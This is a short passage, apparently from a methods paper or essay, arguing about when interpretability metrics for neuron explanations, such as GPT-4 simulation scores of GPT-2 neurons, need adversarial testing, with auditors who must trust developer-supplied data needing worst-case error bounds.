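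The known failures support this view. GPT-4's highest-scoring explanations of GPT-2 neurons had a low average F1 even though nobody had tampered with the explanations. Simulation is also so unstable under new samples of text that measuring its worst case is premature.

Protecting a metric against attack can also make it worse for ordinary use. Capping or binarising activations limits the effect of extreme values, but it discards information that helped correlation identify correct explanations.

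The objection is convincing that anyone choosing a metric today should first rule out those that fail the label tests, then check that scores are stable across samples. It is a weaker reason to ignore worst cases, because methods that keep the best of many candidates already search for high scores. Researchers who compare their own method with others also have a motive to choose settings that favour it, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone.

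The need for adversarial testing depends on who controls the evaluation. An auditor who can collect new images and recompute the score doesn't have to trust the developer's dataset. But if the auditor has to accept the developer's images, explanations and settings, they need to know the largest score error those choices could produce. Averaging over random changes can't measure that.
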